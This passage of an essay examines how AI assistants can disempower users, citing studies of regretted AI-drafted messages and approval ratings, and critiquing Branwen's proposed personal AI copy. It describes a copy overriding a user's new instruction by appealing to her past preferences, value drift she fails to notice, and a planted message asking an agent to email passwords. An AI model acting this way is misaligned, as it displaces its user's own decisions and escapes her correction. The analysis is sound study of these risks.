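One definition counts a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions are out of line with those values. These actions include ones that others take on the person's behalf. Values here are principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time might ask an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates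 their position, the action doesn't express their values, even though they understand the facts and know what they care about. Under this definition, relying on someone else's judgement isn't disempowering by itself.

Readers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For actions, they looked for users who handed value-laden decisions to the AI. They found severe potential for each kind of disempowerment in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. When they included moderate cases, they found potential for at least one kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development.

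Researchers found signs that people had acted out of line with their values in about 270 of 1.5 million conversations (0.018%). In about 50 of these, the AI had drafted or coached messages that people then sent to relatives, former partners or people they hoped to date. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

These people had a much better chance to object than Alice does with her receipt, because they could read each message before sending it. Even so, they later disowned messages they had approved. But it is hard to know what they regretted. Some of the messages led to rejection or a quarrel, and the senders might have been happy with the same words if the reply had been kind. People also regret messages they wrote without help.

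In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people chose to hand over the whole task most often for communication (25.3% of answers). Communication includes both confirming an appointment and trying to save a relationship, and a sensible mandate would treat the two differently.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false. A company that trained an assistant on these ratings alone might therefore teach it to take over more of people's decisions. However, in a test with 360 artificial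 prompts, a model of the kind that Anthropic uses to score replies during training did not strongly encourage or discourage such behaviour.

The observational figure of 0.018% may well be too low, since someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so. But the classifiers also make mistakes, and with such rare events even a few false alarms could raise the figure considerably. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what people did next. They also couldn't tell what those people would have written without help, so they couldn't say how much of the regret the AI caused.

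The ratings have similar limits. Only some users give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them. An experiment could randomly give some users a finished draft and others a few questions about what they want to say, then ask everyone a month later whether they stand by what they sent.

### An AI copy of the user

If an agent closely resembled the person it acted for, it might send fewer messages that she later disowned. In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes a language model that imitates one person's personality, values and preferences, in place of a general assistant that serves everybody. The model would keep training on her writing and her answers to its questions as it worked, so that she would not have to correct the same mistake twice. It would ask whenever it was unsure, which would mean many questions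 at first and eventually only a few hard ones each day. Branwen, who has founded a start-up based on the idea, insists that the model must amplify the person without replacing her, and that nobody else's aims should steer it.

The proposal addresses several of the problems that Cheong and colleagues describe. The copy would have a single principal, although a company would probably still host it. Branwen also expects the copy to be harder to trick. Alice has no reason to email her passwords to a stranger, so a good copy of her wouldn't do it just because a message told it to. Current copies only weakly distinguish one person from another, but Branwen blames this kind of failure on present methods and thinks continuous training would do better.

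Even if it does, Alice could still feel like the author of what the copy does after she has lost control of it. Branwen's standard for a good result is that the person recognises it as what she would have said, only better. One goal is to publish up to three essays a day written almost entirely by the copy, which would leave about 160 minutes to read and check each one. But in Yang's experiment, most people sent a letter that changed their decision, and they found the assistant no pushier than one that obeyed. If Alice reads her copy's opinions every day, her own may also move towards them. She would then approve of more and more of its work, whether it was learning from her or she from it.

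Branwen argues that changes in the copy's values only have to be slow and subtle enough not to matter much within a lifetime, but those are the changes Alice is least likely to notice.

The feeling of authorship doesn't always last. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people felt less ownership of text they published when an AI had ghostwritten it. The people who told Claude "it wasn't me" also noticed a difference, though too late. An AI that copied them well might make that difference harder to notice, because its messages would sound like theirs.

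Asking when unsure solves only part of the problem, because the copy won't ask about mistakes it is confident about. Suppose it handles 600 cases a month for Alice, asks her about 30, and goes ahead with the other 570. If she would have refused 2% of those, it does about 11 things a month that she would have stopped. It could also pick some of its confident cases at random and ask for her answer before showing her its own. With 50 such questions a month, she could expect to find about one disagreement. That would be enough to expose a badly wrong copy, but not a gradually drifting one.

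Alice can also test her control by changing her mind. Suppose she tells the copy that she is giving up concerts until the summer. If it stops buying tickets, it is still following her instructions. If it keeps buying them and sends a note saying she has always loved live music, it is following its record of her instead of what she just told it, even if the note sounds exactly like her.
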